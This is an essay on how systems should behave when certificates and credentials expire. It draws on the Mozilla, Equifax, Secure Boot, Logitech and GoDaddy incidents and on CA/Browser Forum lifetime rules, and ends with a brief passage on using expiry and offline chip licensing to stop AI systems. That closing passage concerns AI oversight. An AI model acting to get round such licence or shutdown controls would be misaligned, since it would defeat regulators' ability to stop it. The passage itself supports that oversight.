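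Saint-Andre and Miller (2019), in *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report*, found that Mozilla knew the expiry date and had already generated a replacement certificate. The team that ran the signing service saw no urgency because it believed that Firefox ignored the dates on signing certificates. The team was partly right. After an earlier outage, Mozilla had made Firefox ignore the end date of each add-on's own certificate, but Firefox still checked the date of the intermediate certificate. Nobody discovered this because the testers never ran Firefox with its clock set forward. When the intermediate certificate expired, Firefox stopped add-ons from working, which nobody at Mozilla had intended.

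Saint-Andre and Miller ask whether it should have been enough for the certificate to be valid when Mozilla signed the add-on. This rule would have prevented the outage. But it would also let a thief with an old signing key sign a malicious add-on with a false date, so the checker needs independent evidence of when the add-on was signed.

### Refuse new work and finish the old

A timestamp provides this evidence. When a developer signs a program, the signing tool sends a hash of the signature to an outside timestamping service, which adds the time and signs the result. Years later, the checker verifies the timestamp and confirms that the developer's certificate was valid at the recorded time. The signature therefore remains valid after the certificate expires, as Microsoft's *Time Stamping Authenticode Signatures* explains for Windows programs. The developer still needs a new certificate to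 sign anything new.

In October 2012, Microsoft (2012) announced that some of its files lacked a proper timestamp, so Windows would stop trusting them when the signing key expired, in some cases within months. Microsoft had to re-sign and redistribute all the affected files, beginning with four security updates.

This option suits installed software because it protects people who already depend on a product. The danger is that the issuer can no longer stop the product by letting the certificate expire. A program signed on the certificate's last day may run for decades, and if it turns out to be harmful, the issuer must revoke the certificate.

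A service that finishes old work after expiry also needs a limit on how long that work may take. For example, a shop could refuse new orders at once and allow ten minutes for payments already under way. Without a limit, a connection opened one second before expiry could stay open for months. (Stopping an AI system halfway through a task is harder, and a later section deals with it.)

### Keep running without updates

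Secure Boot is a PC feature that checks the first programs to run at startup, before Windows loads. The PC's firmware, its built-in software, holds one list of what may run and another of what it must reject. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* explains that anyone with a KEK, a particular kind of key, can change both lists.

Microsoft issued the Secure Boot certificates in 2011. The certificate for the Key Exchange Key (KEK) expired first, on 24 June 2026, according to Space Daily's *In 2011, Microsoft signed the Secure Boot certificates* (2026). The last, which covers the program that loads Windows, expires on 19 October, according to Pixel Magazine's *Certificados do Secure Boot expiram hoje, vê já o teu Windows* (2026). Microsoft had been sending out replacements dated 2023 through its normal updates.

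A PC that missed the replacement Secure Boot certificates still starts, runs its apps and installs ordinary Windows updates, according to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026). It no longer gets new versions of the program that loads Windows, additions to the list of rejected software, or fixes for flaws in the start-up process. Some of those flaws let an attacker bypass BitLocker, the Windows disk encryption.

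This matches what has happened so far. Five days after the last expiry, *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente* (Maldonado, 2026) reported that machines without the new certificates were still starting but had stopped receiving start-up patches. Replacing the certificates caused more visible trouble. In July, *Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked* (Collins, 2026) reported that Microsoft had blocked a Secure Boot update because it was failing on some devices. Some older PCs that no longer get updates from their manufacturer may never be able to install the new certificate.

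The case for this option is strong when the alternative is a machine that won't start. If firmware had refused to load Windows after the end date, the owner of a PC that missed the update could not have used it to download the repair.

A PC that missed the update gradually loses protection without showing any symptom. It worked as well on 20 October as on 18 October, but a start-up flaw discovered in 2027 will stay unfixed on it. Some owners may turn Secure Boot off, which Microsoft warns against because it removes the protection that still works. An organisation that runs many PCs needs to count those without the 2023 certificates and set a date for replacing any that can't take them.

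### Warn and allow a grace period

A grace period gives a thief who has stolen the certificate's key as much extra time as it gives the operator to fix a failed renewal. If a certificate lasts L days, is renewed every r days, and has a grace period of G days, the operator has L − r + G days to fix a failed renewal, and a stolen key works for up to L + G days. For a 90-day certificate renewed on day 60, a 7-day grace period increases the operator's time from 30 days to 37 and the thief's maximum from 90 days to 97.

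A 97-day certificate renewed on day 60 would give the same figures. A grace period is therefore better than a longer lifetime only if something during it makes people act.

The warning has to reach someone who can renew the credential. A browser warning goes to the visitor, who can only leave or click past it, and people who often click past warnings stop reading them. Shutting the service down for five minutes in every hour of the working day will get more attention from its operator than a week of emails.

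Firefox had an accidental grace period of this kind. Each copy rechecked its add-ons about once every 24 hours, at its own time of day. If those times were spread evenly, about 4% of browsers lost their add-ons each hour, and the first users' complaints gave warning before the rest were affected. Before Mozilla had a repair, it sent out a small change that stopped Firefox from rechecking, which kept add-ons working in browsers that had not yet rechecked. A designer could create the same delay on purpose by having 1% of devices enforce the expiry date at once and the others a day later.

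The length of the grace period has to be fixed in advance and counted from the expiry date. If anyone can extend it during an emergency, operators will soon rely on the extension. A grace period also applies when the issuer has deliberately refused to renew, so anyone who needs to be able to stop a system within an hour can't give it a week's grace.

### Carry on as if nothing had happened

In 2017, hackers stole the personal data of nearly 150 million people from Equifax, an American company that collects financial records on consumers. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, reconstructed what happened.

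Equifax had a device that needed a valid certificate to decrypt network traffic and check it for signs of an attack. The certificate expired about ten months before the breach, according to GAO's *Data Protection* (2018), and the device then let through all the traffic it could no longer read instead of blocking it. Attackers got in during May 2017. Over 76 days, they sent about 9,000 queries to Equifax's databases and took the results out in small amounts over encrypted connections. On 29 July, staff found the expired certificate during a routine check and replaced it. The device began inspecting traffic again, and staff soon saw signs of the intrusion.

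The quick discovery is good evidence that a working device would have revealed the attack much earlier. It would not have kept the attackers out, because they used a flaw in web software that Equifax had failed to patch.

By GAO's figures, the device had not inspected encrypted traffic for about a year when staff replaced the certificate. A report by Republican staff of the House Oversight Committee puts the period at 19 months. The committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) describes a 14-month investigation that covered more than 122,000 pages of documents, and calls the breach "entirely preventable". According to SiliconANGLE (2018), Equifax complained of "significant inaccuracies" in the staff report and disputed many of its findings. Mozilla, by comparison, learned of its own expired certificate in about an hour.

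According to the House report, Equifax also had more than 300 expired certificates, including 79 for monitoring important domains. Monitoring certificates are easy to neglect because customers don't notice when one expires.

If the device had blocked traffic instead, Equifax's customers would have lost a service on the day the certificate expired. Equifax would probably have renewed it within hours, long before the attackers arrived, and a short outage would have been far cheaper than the breach. But there is a reasonable argument for letting traffic through, and it is the better choice for a hospital network, because otherwise a fault in a security tool can shut down the organization it protects.

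An operator who lets traffic through needs a separate alarm. One option is an hourly test that sends a harmless file through the device, which should flag it, and calls someone if it doesn't. This test also catches faults unrelated to certificates. For a database of financial records, the device should also start blocking traffic if nobody repairs it within a set time, such as 24 hours.

Ignoring an end date can be right when the check protects little and stopping would do real damage. Because Android deliberately ignored the end dates of root certificates, millions of old phones stayed connected after September 2021. A ventilator should likewise keep working when its certificate expires, but it should raise an alarm.

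### Recovery tools that need the expired credential

An expired certificate can also disable the tools for replacing it. On 6 January 2026, Mac users began reporting that Options+ and G HUB, Logitech's apps for customising mice and keyboards, would not start, according to Logitech's help page for business customers (2026). Their custom buttons and scrolling went back to the default settings. The expired certificate secured messages between parts of the software on the same computer.

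The apps' own updater depended on the same certificate, so it could not download the patch. Each user had to find the right web page, download the patch and install it by hand (Logitech, 2026). It covered the four newest versions of macOS, and people on macOS 12 needed a separate tool. The edition that companies install on many computers at once failed too, even though it works offline. Users who had already uninstalled the app to fix the problem risked losing their settings, which the patch would have preserved.

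Logitech's apps stopped working when their certificate expired because Logitech had added a check for it. Several news reports blamed macOS, but the developer Jeff Johnson, quoted in *Logitech Certificate Expiration Breaks App* (2026), pointed out that macOS runs apps with expired certificates normally. An end date does little to protect messages that never leave the computer, so the apps could probably have kept running safely with a warning. At the very least, the updater should not have relied on the same certificate.

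Mozilla faced a similar circular dependency in 2019. It had switched off its signing service as a precaution, then found that its repair was an add-on that needed a signature, so engineers had to work around the shutdown.

A much larger circular dependency is due to take effect in 2027. Some of the certificates that PCs use to confirm they are talking to the real Windows Update servers expire on 17 May and 19 June. Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* (2026) warns that a PC without the replacements will lose access to Windows Update, which is how most PCs would get them. Most supported versions of Windows need the July 2026 security update or a later one before the deadline. After that, administrators can still download the update manually from Microsoft's catalogue or send it out with management tools, but unsupported versions will need an upgrade. PCs that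 get their updates from a company's own update server are not affected.

An operator can look for such circular dependencies on paper by listing, for each credential, the tools staff would use to replace it, then the credentials those tools need, and so on until the list ends or returns to its starting point. Suppose the new certificate is in a password vault that requires staff to sign in, and the sign-in service is down because its certificate has expired. A copy of the vault's contents that doesn't require the sign-in service would break the circle. Update tools should have their own credential, which expires at least several months before or after the credential of the product they repair.

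### Emergency credentials

The last resort is usually a credential that the operator keeps offline. Mozilla's repair needed a new intermediate certificate, which only the root key could sign. That key was in a hardware security module, a device that signs with a key but doesn't let anyone copy it, and an engineer had to drive to the secure location where it was kept. The first certificates were not quite right, and each took an hour or two to test. Mozilla began sending out the repair at 02:44 Pacific time, less than nine hours after it learned of the problem, and most users had it 6 to 12 hours later.

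Mozilla was still right to keep the root key offline, because anyone who stole it could have signed malicious add-ons for every Firefox user. The drive to reach the key would have mattered less if Mozilla had practised making the certificate beforehand.

An emergency credential is dangerous because it can keep a system running after the normal issuer has stopped renewing. Several restrictions reduce the risk:

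- Two people from different teams have to act together to use it, and a written list names enough deputies to cover holidays.
- It can grant only a short renewal, for example 48 hours, so that the normal process has to take over again.
- Every use sends an alert to people who were not involved in it.
- There are two copies in different buildings, and the operator replaces both after any use.
- It appears on the list of credentials with its own end date, because an emergency credential that expired last year is no help.

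Before anyone restarts the system, they have to ask the issuer whether it missed the renewal or refused it. If the issuer refused, the system has stopped for a reason and should stay stopped until the people with the authority to refuse reverse that decision.

### Restarting in stages

Clients can't always reconnect all at once after an expired credential is replaced. O2 restored its data service in stages in 2018 to avoid overloading the network, and services that issue tokens face the same problem. If a million clients have lost their tokens and the issuer can handle 500 requests a second, serving them all takes at least 33 minutes. If each client retries every ten seconds, the issuer receives 100,000 requests a second, 200 times its capacity, and may fail again. Clients should therefore wait a random time before retrying and wait longer after each failure. The operator can let in 5% of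 clients first, then 20%, then the rest, checking at each stage that they can do their normal work.

A hasty repair can cause further damage. Some Firefox users lost add-on data, including the settings of an add-on that keeps online accounts separate. Mozilla had sent the repair through a system meant for experiments because that system reached browsers faster than normal updates. It required users to share usage data, so Mozilla collected data it did not want and had to delete. People who had turned the system off, and everyone using Firefox on Android, had to wait for a new version of the browser. According to Mozilla's *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (2019), the company released eight versions of the repair and six Firefox updates over the following weeks, partly because urgency and a shortage of testers had let defects through.

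Each emergency measure also needs an owner and a date for its removal. Mozilla removed the change that stopped Firefox from rechecking add-ons. But the check it had switched off after the earlier outage stayed off, which was part of the reason its signing team misjudged the 2019 expiry.

### Rehearsing an expiry

Setting a test system's clock past the expiry date shows what will stop working. In *Expired Developer ID Installer and application certificates*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an Apple engineer says that apps with a timestamp should survive the expiry but advises developers to test this on a Mac with its clock set forward.

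An operator can go further by rehearsing the recovery. The operator lets a credential expire on a copy of the system, then asks staff to restore it without the person who normally does the renewals or any tool that depends on the expired credential. The rehearsal includes driving to wherever the emergency key is kept. Saint-Andre and Miller found that confusion about responsibilities and emergency contacts slowed Mozilla's response, and that its outside testers were not immediately available. A rehearsal would probably have exposed both problems.

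The most useful result of the exercise is the recovery time. If recovery took 14 hours, a repair margin of 12 hours is too short, and the operator has to speed up recovery or renew earlier. The operator should repeat the exercise at least once a year and after any change to the sign-in system, where new circular dependencies are most likely to appear.

### Which behaviour suits which system

| Kind of system | Behaviour at expiry | Safeguard it needs |
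|---|---|---|
| Website or service that handles private data | Stop | An outside check that warns well before the end date |
| Online payments | Refuse new payments and finish those under way | A limit of a few minutes on unfinished payments |
| Software that people have already installed | Keep running; accept new versions only under a new certificate | Timestamped signatures, and revocation for harmful programs |
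| Start-up checks on PCs | Keep starting, without start-up updates | A visible warning and a count of machines that missed the replacement |
| Company's internal tools | Allow a few days' grace, then stop | Short, deliberate interruptions during the grace period |
| Device that inspects traffic to sensitive data | Pass traffic for up to a day, then block it | An hourly test file and an immediate alarm |
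| Mobile network or medical equipment | Keep running | A constant alarm to staff, and no automatic restart |
| Updater or other recovery tool | Keep working when the main product's credential expires | A separate credential with a different end date |

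## Choosing a lifetime and answering requests for a longer one

An operator that needs more time to fix failed renewals can renew earlier or get credentials that last longer. Longer-lasting credentials are usually less work, because they take one settings change and don't require more frequent renewals. But they also let anyone who should no longer have access keep it for longer.

### Repair margin and stop delay

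A credential has a lifetime, L, and the operator replaces it after a renewal interval, r. If the replacement fails, the operator has a repair margin of L − r to fix the problem before the old credential expires.

If the issuer decides to stop renewing, perhaps because the holder is a thief or has lost the right to a domain, the holder can carry on until the current credential expires. That credential is r days old and has L − r left if the decision comes just before a renewal is due, and has L left if it comes just after one. The stop delay therefore lies between L − r and L, and averages L − r/2 if the decision is equally likely to come at any time.

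The table assumes the usual rule, which is to renew after two-thirds of the lifetime. The remaining third is the repair margin, the time available to fix a failed renewal. It is also the shortest stop delay, the least time it takes to cut off a holder by refusing renewal, because systems that check the certificate or token can't distinguish a refused renewal from a failed one. Each extra day for repairs therefore also gives an unwanted holder another day of access.

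| Lifetime (L) | Renewal interval (r) | Repair margin | Stop delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 398 days | 265 days | 133 days | 133 to 398 days |
| 200 days | 133 days | 67 days | 67 to 200 days |
| 100 days | 67 days | 33 days | 33 to 100 days |
| 47 days | 31 days | 16 days | 16 to 47 days |
| 6 days | 4 days | 2 days | 2 to 6 days |

These limits apply to a stolen key only if the operator makes a new key at each renewal. Servers send their certificates to every visitor, so if the operator keeps the old key, the thief can collect each new certificate and go on impersonating the site.

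An operator can also calculate the lifetime from its needs. If a system must stop within D days of the decision to stop it, and staff need M days for repairs, the lifetime can be at most D days and the renewal interval at most D − M days. For example, a system that must stop within seven days, with three days for repairs, can use seven-day credentials renewed at least every four days. If repairs take longer than D days, no lifetime will work, and the operator has to speed up the repairs.

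### How often renewals can fail

An operator that renews 1,000 certificates once a year and misses 0.5% of the renewals will have five outages a year. If it renews each certificate 12 times a year, it makes 12,000 renewals, and the same miss rate causes 60 outages. To get back to five, it can miss only about 0.04% of renewals.

The number of outages a year is the number of certificates times the yearly renewals per certificate times the miss rate, so when renewals become more frequent, the miss rate has to fall in proportion to keep outages from rising. An operator that renews 1,000 six-day certificates every four days makes about 91,000 renewals a year. To have no more than about five outages a year, it can miss only one renewal in 18,000, a rate far lower than people renewing by hand will achieve.

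The calculation fits manual renewal better than automated renewal. Someone who renews by hand can forget any renewal, so each extra one adds a chance of failure. A program normally succeeds every time until something changes, such as a firewall rule or a password, and then fails every time until someone fixes it. Suppose such changes break the renewal of 100 of the 1,000 certificates each year. The operator then has about 100 faults to fix, however often the program runs. If staff fix 95 of them in time, there are five outages. Staff have 133 days to fix each fault with 398-day certificates, but only 16 with 47-day certificates.

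For an automated system, a shorter lifetime therefore mainly reduces the time available for repairs. The advantage is that a fault appears within about a month of the change that caused it. An engineer can usually remember last month's firewall change, but may have left the company by the time a yearly renewal fails.

### How the limit fell from five years to 47 days

Issuers once sold website certificates that lasted up to ten years, according to The SSL Store's *CAB Forum Unlikely To Vote For 1 Year Certificate Ballot*. The CA/Browser Forum's first common rules set a maximum of 60 months, and the limit has fallen ever since.

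| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime | Who set it |
|---|---|---|
| The first common rules | 60 months | CA/Browser Forum |
| 1 April 2015 | 39 months, with some exemptions until June 2016 | CA/Browser Forum |
| 1 March 2018 | 825 days | CA/Browser Forum |
| 1 September 2020 | 398 days | Browser makers, after the Forum had rejected it |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | CA/Browser Forum |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | CA/Browser Forum |
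| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | CA/Browser Forum |

The CA/Browser Forum adopts a rule only if at least two-thirds of the voting issuers and more than half of the voting browser makers support it. In February 2017, Ryan Sleevi of Google proposed a 398-day limit in *Ballot 185* (2017), but neither group gave it enough votes. Google and Mozilla voted for it, Microsoft and the Chinese company Qihoo 360 voted against, and Apple abstained. Microsoft agreed that lifetimes should fall but called this one "too short to be workable". According to Helme, Let's Encrypt was the only issuer in favour. A month later, *Ballot 193* (2017) set the limit at 825 days, with no votes against.

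Sleevi tried again with the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019). All seven members on the browser side voted for a one-year limit, but the issuers rejected it by 20 votes to 11, with two abstentions. The browser makers then imposed the limit themselves. CircleID (2020) reported that from 1 September 2020 all browsers would refuse new certificates that lasted longer. The browser makers could do this because a certificate that browsers reject is useless to a website.

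The April 2025 vote on a 47-day limit was far more one-sided. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) lists 25 issuers in favour, none against and five abstaining, and all four browser makers that voted (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla) supported it. Six of the issuers that had opposed a one-year limit in 2019 supported the 47-day limit: Certum, D-TRUST, GlobalSign, GoDaddy, Izenpe and SwissSign. They may have changed their minds as automation spread. But they had also seen in 2020 that the browser makers could act without them, and some issuers sell the automation that a shorter limit requires. Their votes are therefore weak evidence that website owners can cope with 47 days.

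The 200-, 100- and 47-day limits are based on calendar months. In *TLS Certificate Lifetimes Will Officially Reduce to 47 Days*, Davidson (2025) explained for DigiCert that 47 days is one 31-day month, plus half a month, plus one spare day. The 200-day limit is six months plus 16 days, while the 100-day limit is three months plus only eight. An operator that renews on a calendar schedule will have about 16 days to fix a failed renewal under the present limit, eight from March 2027, and 16 again from March 2029. Renewing after two-thirds of the lifetime leaves 33 days on a 100-day certificate instead of eight.

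### The case for short lifetimes

Wilson proposed the 47-day limit partly because revocation is unreliable and the facts in a certificate go out of date. Those facts can be older than the certificate, because an issuer may reuse an earlier check that the holder controls the domain. In 2019, an issuer could use an 825-day-old check for a certificate that lasted another 825 days, so a mistake could survive for about four and a half years. From March 2029, the maximum will be 57 days, because a check may be at most 10 days old and a certificate may last at most 47 days.

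Shorter lifetimes also make it easier to replace weak cryptography. If researchers break a signature method and issuers stop using it at once, the last website certificate that relies on it will expire within 47 days instead of 398.

A recent attack shows the danger of long lifetimes. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Google says counterfeit TLS certificates of major services stolen by hackers* that attackers hijacked three country-code domains, the endings such as ".uk" that belong to countries. Someone who controls a domain for even an hour can pass the issuer's check and obtain a certificate that looks genuine. If revocation fails, browsers will accept the certificate until it expires, up to 200 days under the present limit.

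Wilson also said that the rules have always required issuers to revoke some certificates within 24 hours. Holders should therefore be able to replace any certificate within a day, although Wilson conceded that many do not work that way. Shorter lifetimes would push them to automate. Wilson expected automation to make renewal more reliable, but described it as a side benefit of the ballot.

Lifetimes may soon fall much further. Browser makers are preparing a new type of certificate that can withstand attacks by quantum computers, and Google plans to have it in use by the end of 2027. *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates* (Ristić, 2026) reports that Apple has announced a seven-day limit for these certificates. Ristić favours short lifetimes "in the right hands" but warns that they leave very little time for repairs. During the changeover, a website may need up to four certificates at once,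 each with its own renewals.

### Let's Encrypt's current lifetimes

Let's Encrypt is shortening certificate lifetimes faster than the rules require. As of December 2026, its certificates last 90 days by default, and users can choose 45 days or six instead. The default drops to 64 days on 10 February 2027, according to Let's Encrypt's *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026). The last 90-day certificate should expire on 11 May 2027. The default then drops to 45 days on 16 February 2028, according to Let's Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* (2025).

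This change will break some scripts. A script that always renews on day 60 leaves 30 days to fix a failed renewal with a 90-day certificate, but only four with a 64-day certificate. A 45-day certificate would expire 15 days before the script renewed it. Let's Encrypt suggests searching scripts and written instructions for numbers such as 60, 80 and 83.

Let's Encrypt will also shorten the time it reuses a check of domain control, from 30 days now to 10 days in February 2027 and seven hours in 2028. To make frequent checks easier, it is working on a method, DNS-PERSIST-01, that it expected to offer in 2026. The operator creates one DNS record and leaves it there, so the renewal program no longer needs a token, which could itself expire, to edit the domain's records.

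### Objections from certificate holders

Before the 2019 vote, three issuers asked their customers about a one-year limit. Entrust's representative, Bailey (2019), reported in *Ballot SC22* that 82% of the combined 3,850 organisations opposed it.

| Issuer | Replies | Opposed | Use of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiCert | 545 | 81% | 70% used none |
| Entrust | 573 | 83% | 75% used none |
| GoDaddy | 2,732 | 82% | 26% used at least some |

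In *Ballot SC22*, Hollebeek (2019) posted the comments that DigiCert had received. "It is already such a pain to deal with SSL certs," one customer wrote, adding that the change would "double the pain". Another called it "overly disruptive for VOIP systems", which carry phone calls over the internet. A third, responsible for about 2,300 students as well as staff, described an "already stretched department". According to Bailey, some customers opposed automation on security grounds, and others said it was "simply not possible in certain environments".

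These surveys are not neutral, because Entrust and GoDaddy both voted against the limit and people with a complaint are more likely to answer. But the answers about automation are informative, because most respondents would have had to do the extra work by hand. If one manual renewal takes an hour, an organisation with 1,000 certificates spends 1,000 hours a year on yearly renewals. Monthly renewals take 12,000 hours, the work of six or seven full-time employees.

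Automatic renewal is the obvious choice for ordinary web servers, but some old equipment accepts a new certificate only through a menu on its own screen, and some can't accept one at all. The 47-day limit covers only certificates from public authorities, so a device that relies on its maker's private root can use certificates with a longer lifetime.

Other holders depend on business partners to deploy new certificates. The SSL Store quotes an engineer, Kevin Jones, who needed "weeks of coordination" to deploy each new certificate with a partner company. Usually this is because the partner's system accepts only one particular certificate, so someone there has to install each replacement. The partner can avoid this work by checking the chain of trust instead.

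Four of the five issuers that abstained in 2025 gave their reasons, which Helme collected. IdenTrust supported automation but saw no security benefit in shorter lifetimes for certificates that also state a company's name, which a person often has to check. The ballot largely addresses this objection because it lets an issuer reuse a check of the company's name for 398 days, even if the issuer renews the certificate every month.

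The Taiwanese issuer TWCA thought that the step from 100 days to 47 was too drastic, and feared that some websites would give up encryption. TWCA has a point, because a browser shows only a small warning for an unencrypted site but a full-page warning for an expired certificate. Helme thinks that websites will not go back to being unencrypted, and is probably right about most of them. Japan Registry Services agreed with the aim but was not sure that everyone could meet the timetable. SECOM, another Japanese issuer, could not justify the cost of 47 days rather than 90. Helme replies that nobody should be renewing by hand at 90 days either.

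### Dependence on the issuer

The holder of a short-lived certificate also needs its issuer to be available more often. Antipov noted that Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates for several hours in May 2026. A pause that long is harmless to a holder with two days left for repairs, but it could cause outages among those who wait until the last day to renew.

An issuer can also leave the business. In October 2026, Slashdot's *As eMudhra Exits Cert Business, Users Face New PKI Trust Decisions* (2026) relayed a report that the issuer eMudhra was abandoning the global market for website certificates. A customer whose certificate has 133 days left can choose and test a new issuer, but one with two days left needs to already have an account with a second issuer and a renewal program that can use it.

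An issuer's mistake can force it to revoke even long-lived certificates early. In July 2026, CESNET's *Information on HARICA Incidents* (2026) warned users that the issuer HARICA had broken its own written policy and was about to revoke all the server certificates it had issued through a shared service between 27 March and 20 July. Some administrators had just renewed theirs because of an earlier incident and had to do it again. The issuer SSL.com had revoked certificates in April because of a fault in a supplier's software, according to its *Compliance Update* (2026). In both cases, holders who could replace their certificates quickly were better off, regardless of how much lifetime the certificates had left.

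### GoDaddy's mass revocation

GoDaddy's revocation of October 2026 tested this on a much larger scale. The company gives its own account in *GoDaddy*, a thread on Mozilla's bug tracker. An outsider noticed that some of its certificates contained the wrong policy numbers and web links, and so did not match its published policy document. The mismatch made no practical difference to anyone's security. GoDaddy stopped issuing certificates, corrected the document and resumed.

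The certificates still broke the rules, and GoDaddy had five days to revoke them. It began contacting customers by email, text message and phone on 14 October, and later reported its progress in a second thread on Mozilla's tracker. By the deadline, 23:45 UTC on 18 October, it had revoked 170,566 certificates, or about 42%. Less than six hours later the total was 227,422. GoDaddy had probably been delaying some revocations so that customers could install replacements first.

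By 22 October no affected certificate was still valid. According to Antipov, GoDaddy had corrected the total to 403,643, of which it had revoked 378,067, and the other 25,576 had expired. GBC's *Government websites inaccessible following error by website security company* (2026) reported that, on the same day, the government of Gibraltar was still installing replacements and some of its websites were inaccessible or showed warnings.

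About 98% of the affected certificates stated only a domain name. An issuer can check these entirely by software, so manual checks of company names can't explain most of the delay. It more likely came from the holders' own procedures and GoDaddy's caution with large customers and public services.

The episode is strong evidence that many holders cannot replace a certificate within a day, which Wilson thinks they should be able to do. It is weaker evidence about which holders can, because GoDaddy counted revocations rather than working replacements and did not publish how many of its customers used automation.

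Six-day certificates would have made the revocation unnecessary. The rules exempt certificates that short-lived from revocation, and all those with the error would have expired within six days of GoDaddy's correction. Holders would have received correct ones at their next normal renewal. But GoDaddy also had to stop issuing certificates while it corrected the document. Holders who renewed on day four would have had only two days left on their certificates, so a longer stop would have begun to cause outages among them.

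### Whether shorter lifetimes reduce outages

Supporters of short lifetimes have claimed that they reduce outages as well as thefts. Sleevi argued in the 2019 ballot that holders of two-year certificates often forgot how or when to replace them, and that replacing them yearly would lead to fewer disruptions. This is plausible, but neither that ballot nor the one in 2025 contains outage figures. Bailey complained in 2019 that nobody had provided a full security analysis either. Entrust later made a similar complaint about Google's proposal for a 90-day limit, in a message on The Mail Archive.

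In a 2026 DigiCert survey of companies, 34% had experienced an outage because of an expired certificate, and nearly a quarter put the cost of their worst certificate incident above $250,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Certificate failures can cost firms over $250,000*). Nearly three-quarters had at least five hours of downtime from certificate problems in the past year, but only 40% reported downtime from mismanaged certificates. These two results are hard to reconcile unless the questions went to different groups.

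DigiCert sells software that automates renewal, so it benefits if companies worry about outages. The 34% figure is still believable, given how many large and competent companies have had such an outage. More than half of the organisations had over 1,000 certificates. If the 34% covers one year, and a typical company renews 1,000 certificates once each in that year, it misses about 0.04% of renewals. At the same rate, a company that renewed each certificate 12 times a year would have about five outages a year. This rough estimate suggests that companies would need to miss a smaller share of renewals than they do now to avoid having more outages.

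The survey reports no comparison between companies that use short lifetimes and companies that use long ones. The survey also came too early to measure the effect of the new 200-day limit. A 200-day certificate issued on 15 March 2026, the first day of that limit, expired on 1 October, after Pogorelec's article appeared on 14 September. Some 398-day certificates issued before the change will remain valid until April 2027.

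In a survey by the certificate issuer Sectigo, 40% of IT leaders said that automation had made them ready for 47-day certificates, while 61% automated half or fewer of their renewals (Zorz, 2026, *IT bosses are confident they've found the certificates they don't know about*). These figures are compatible, because the 40% could be almost exactly the companies that automate more than half. But only 4% described their certificate management as fully automated (Ivezic, 2026, *State of Crypto Agility 2026*), so most of those who feel ready must still be doing some of the work by hand, and missed renewals are most likely for those certificates. Sectigo also sells automation and supported the 47-day ballot.

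These ballots and surveys do not establish that shorter lifetimes reduce outages. Individual outages can't settle the question, because both the ten-year Chromecast certificate and the failed test sites' 30-day certificates caused outages. A useful study would count outages per 1,000 certificates per year, separately for manual and automatic renewal, and follow the same companies through the lifetime cuts of 2027 and 2029.

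The security benefit needs less evidence, since a stolen certificate with a 47-day lifetime can't do damage after it expires. Short lifetimes therefore seem better for certificates that a program renews and somebody monitors, but they will probably cause more outages where people still renew by hand.

### Why lifetimes tend to grow

After an outage, the operator knows exactly what harm the expiry caused, and often someone proposes a longer lifetime. The change takes a few minutes and postpones the next expiry, but it also lets a stolen credential work for longer. Nobody sees the harm from that unless there is a theft, and then the victims may be the operator's users.

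A longer lifetime also makes the next renewal harder. Staff who renew every month know the procedure, but whoever last did it five years ago may have forgotten it or left. The next expiry is then more likely to cause an outage and another request for an extension.

After the Chromecast failure, Google replaced a ten-year certificate with one that lasts until 2045. Even a temporary extension, such as the longer access tokens OpenAI used during its sign-in outage, can easily become permanent.

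Holders also press for exemptions. When the Forum cut the maximum lifetime to 39 months in 2015, it let issuers continue to sell 60-month certificates for some existing systems until 30 June 2016. An issuer could do this only if it documented that the system would fail with a shorter lifetime, had no known security risks and was expensive to patch or replace. Apple also made a small concession on the 47-day timetable by moving the dates back before the vote.

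On the public web, browser makers can resist pressure for longer lifetimes by refusing any certificate that lasts too long. Nobody does this inside a company that issues its own certificates. The team that suffers the outages often also chooses the lifetime, so it has a strong incentive to choose a long one.

### Answering a request for a longer lifetime

Someone who asks for a longer lifetime usually has a real problem, which another change can often solve.

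| Reason for the request | Answer to try first |
|---|---|
| Repairs take too long | Renew earlier and keep the lifetime the same |
| Staff can't keep up with renewals | Automate the whole process, including the server reload and the outside check |
| The issuer may be unavailable | Set up a second issuer and test it regularly |
| A partner has to install each new certificate | Have the partner check the chain of trust instead |
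| An old device can't accept new certificates | Put a newer machine in front of it that holds the public certificate and passes on the traffic |

Renewing earlier is the most useful alternative to a longer lifetime. Suppose a team renews its 47-day certificates on day 31, which leaves 16 days to fix a failed renewal before the certificate expires, and the team wants 33. It could switch to 100-day certificates and renew them on day 67, but an unwanted holder might then keep access for 100 days. Renewing the 47-day certificates every 14 days also leaves 33 days for repairs, and keeps the longest an unwanted holder could have access at 47 days.

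Renewing earlier means 26 renewals a year instead of 12, which hardly matters when a program does the renewing. It also raises the average stop delay from about 31 days to 40, because the holder's current certificate is newer on average when the issuer decides to stop. With the 100-day certificate, the average delay would be about 67 days.

A longer lifetime is sometimes right, for example for a sensor inside a wall that nobody can update. The credential should work only for that device and give access to as little as possible, so a thief gains little from it. The approval should name the device, the reason and the date the exemption ends, as the 2015 rules did. It should come from someone accountable for the damage a stolen credential could do, because the team that asked is thinking mainly about outages.

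## Making AI systems depend on renewal

Website owners accept expiry because it limits the damage from stolen keys, but they don't want the website to stop working. Several designs for AI use expiry mainly as a way to stop the system. In some, the chip checks for a current licence and won't run without one. In others, the services that an AI agent uses reject its requests once its credential has expired.

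### Offline licensing

Under offline licensing, an AI chip works only while it has an unused licence from a regulator. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) credits the idea to two reports from January 2024, one by Kulp and colleagues for the research organisation RAND and the other by Aarne, Fist and Withers. Both reports broadly surveyed controls that chipmakers could build into chips. Petrie worked out the simplest version of offline licensing in detail, so that a chipmaker could add it to existing chips by updating their firmware.

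The immediate aim was to enforce US limits on AI chip exports, since a smuggled or stolen chip would soon stop working. Regulators could also withhold licences from approved owners if a dangerous AI system emerged.

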